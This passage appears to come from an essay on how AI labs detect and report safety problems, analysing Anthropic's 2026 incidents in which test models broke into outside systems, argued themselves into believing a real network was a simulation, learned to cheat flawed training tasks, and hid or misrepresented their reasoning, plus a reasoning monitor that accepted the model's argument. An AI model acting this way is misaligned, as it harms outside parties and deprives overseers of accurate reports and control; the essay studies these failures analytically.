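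Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives part of the explanation. The company monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterward. Sampling is a poor way to find something as rare as the three incidents, which involved six runs out of 141,006. A random sample of one record in a hundred would have had about a 6 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including any of the six. For one record in ten, the chance would have been only 47 percent, and the reviewer would still have had to recognize what the record showed.

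The first search was incomplete. An AI agent that helped select the records missed a set of tests that had also been connected to the internet. Employees found these tests in August while collecting material for METR's independent investigation. They included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems that January. METR's review was thus useful before it began, because Anthropic had to assemble a complete set of records for someone else. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look, and found no other case as serious as these four.

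Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular noticed the open connection until July. If so, no employee had raised a concern that a manager could ignore. This resembles Edmondson's hospital case, in which six people walked past the wrong bag. But Anthropic's account is incomplete. Casar had asked whether anyone at either company saw unusual activity before 23 July and who was responsible for checking the network logs, and he complained in his second letter that Anthropic had not answered. His questions are fair because a team at OpenAI had seen its models communicating without authorization as early as late May, and nobody had passed on how serious it was.

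### A first explanation that did not last

In its July report, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to a badly configured test. The models had been told they were in a simulation and seemed to have believed it. On this reading, little was wrong with the models themselves.

The company withdrew much of this explanation on 9 September. Anthropic now said the models had two faults: they tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were reckless about harm when pursuing a task. Its researchers had restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the record after changing what it could see. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Anthropic acknowledged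 that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model had said.

Anthropic's own staff publicly overturned the first explanation in six weeks, even though it was the more comfortable one for the company. This counts in favor of the cohesive team, as does the speed of the July report, since the affected organizations needed to know quickly. Anthropic could have had the benefits of speed with fewer drawbacks if it had reported in July what the models did and left open why they did it.

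Anthropic's tests before release had not detected misalignment this serious. None of them had paired a task that had no legitimate solution with mixed signals about whether the environment was real. OpenAI had a similar gap when it released a flattering version of GPT-4o without a test for flattery. Anthropic has now added tests for this behavior and expects that other gaps remain. METR's investigators have access to records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to give them confidential information. The investigators may therefore be able to determine whether anyone had noticed something odd without telling others.

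### Alarms that people dismissed

Staff in another part of the company did raise a concern. Anthropic trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. If a task has a loophole, the model may learn to cheat. In February 2026 staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer", including in tasks that had never mentioned one. OpenAI's testers had similarly noticed an oddity in GPT-4o's style, but this time the company acted on it at some expense, discarding three days of training and restarting from before the habit appeared.

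By the spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. It also discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalized the models' private reasoning, which may teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month. During the freeze it flagged problems such as loopholes and broken instructions in more than 10 percent of the tasks in use, and returned those tasks to training only after they were fixed.

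Even so, flawed tasks stayed in use. Automated monitors had correctly flagged some of them, but the human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false positives. Even careful people can do this when most warnings are false. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tasks, 100 are flawed, and a monitor flags 90 of those along with 270 sound ones, so three warnings in four are false. A reviewer with a long queue soon learns this and may start to dismiss the real warnings too. NASA's managers came to accept falling foam in a similar way. Anthropic says it is making warnings harder to dismiss and trying to make the monitors more precise. Improving precision is probably more important, because making warnings harder to dismiss would, on its own, only lengthen the queue.

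Another, longer lapse involved the automated filters that Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report, which also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that mistakes at least this bad were no surprise, but that the company's decision to reveal them all was, assuming it is not leaving out the worst.

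In April, Anthropic was repairing its training tasks and restored the missing filters. It had also begun a company-wide security effort. That same month, at least one of its models was attacking a real company during a test. In its security effort, Anthropic had overlooked evaluations, especially those built by outside partners.

### When the colleague is a model

Some of Anthropic's researchers now supervise more work than they do themselves. By June 2026, Claude was writing over 80 percent of the code added to the company's own software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. The company also uses Claude to search records for signs of trouble, as it did in July. One model may therefore have to detect a problem and another pass it on before a person hears about it.

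One test in the September assessment bears on how that might fail. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning to catch sabotage and reckless behavior, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had argued at length that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted the argument. In another experiment, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognize that the system was real.

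The copies had the same training and abilities as the original. They lacked only its history of reasoning and its commitment to finishing the task, and this helped them judge the evidence better. This suggests that a reviewer should sometimes see the raw evidence before hearing anyone's explanation, which is close to the logic behind separating the telescope's imaging teams. The finding comes from one model and one incident, and people may behave differently. Copies of a single model also share any fault that came from their training, so their opinions would not be independent even if a hundred of them agreed.

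Anthropic has also begun to test its auditors with planted faults, much as LIGO tested its analysts with planted signals. Researchers trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, to see whether its usual pre-release audits would expose them. The 2025 sabotage report had cited those audits as evidence that Claude was safe. Without a test like this, a clean audit could mean either that the model is harmless or that the audit is weak. METR raised the same problem in March when it questioned how sensitive the alignment assessment was.

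The scaling policy recommends that, once AI systems do much of the research and analysis behind the company's risk assessments, developers consider whether a model has manipulated the evidence. Such manipulation would be a new problem for the study of large collaborations. Hardwig's physicists could not check one another's work, but they had good reason to think their colleagues were trying to get it right.

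### Two dozen sources

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The article, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and said some of these models hid or misrepresented their reasoning. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also an argument over whether to keep future models for internal use only.

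Researchers and employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. The company said it had already delayed early training of a recent model to allow more security work. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

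The article is good evidence that serious concern exists inside the two companies, but weaker evidence of how common it is. Two dozen people are a small part of two large workforces, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Mills also mostly does not distinguish between the companies, so the complaint about executives might apply to one more than the other. The debates she describes evidently took place openly among colleagues, but the sources doubted whether the people with the power to stop would do so.

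Senior people at Anthropic have voiced some of the same worries under their own names. Mills quotes the company's alignment lead, linking to Hubinger's account on X, as writing in September that development was becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". Leading a red team does not seem to have damaged Hubinger's career, but he was quoting an essay by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, so he was not contradicting his superiors. A junior employee who thinks that a particular model should never be released is more exposed, and California's SB 53 would not protect her if she told a journalist.

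### What a shared employer changes

The argument for a cohesive team is that people who work closely together know what is normal. Someone could recognize that notes to "the reviewer" were strange only if they knew which training tasks mentioned a reviewer. A unified company can also act quickly on a concern once its leaders accept it. During the security effort that began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. By contrast, OpenAI's Superalignment team could not get the computing power it asked for.

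Shared context also includes shared assumptions. Everyone involved in the cybersecurity tests assumed that the practice network was sealed, and each company seems to have relied on the other to make sure. Anthropic looks for alignment researchers who will "pick up slack" outside their job descriptions, which helps with gaps people can see but less with a gap that two organizations each think the other has covered. A rule that someone must confirm the network is closed before each test, which Anthropic now asks of its partners, would have helped more than team spirit.

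Pay adds to the effect of loyalty. Alignment researchers at Anthropic receive equity on top of a salary of more than $300,000, and the company's shares now trade on the stock market. If delaying a new model would lower the share price by 3 percent and a serious accident would halve it, an employee who thought only of her shares would favor a delay that prevented an accident only if the accident's probability were above 6 percent. At that probability, the expected loss from the accident equals the 3 percent loss from the delay. At 5 percent she would prefer to release the model, although almost nobody would accept that risk of a disaster that mainly harmed other people.

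These figures are invented too, and many people join an alignment team because they care about more than money. The effect on a meeting may matter more than the effect on any one person. If 20 colleagues each hold shares worth $1 million, someone who argues for the delay is asking them to give up a total of $600,000. Hill's objection at LSND threatened his colleagues' paper and perhaps their funding, but not their savings.

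Deadlines add to this, because people see the downsides of waiting immediately but may never see the benefits. A researcher can share all of her colleagues' goals, believe that they want to hear bad news, and still decide to wait until after the launch to raise a half-formed doubt.
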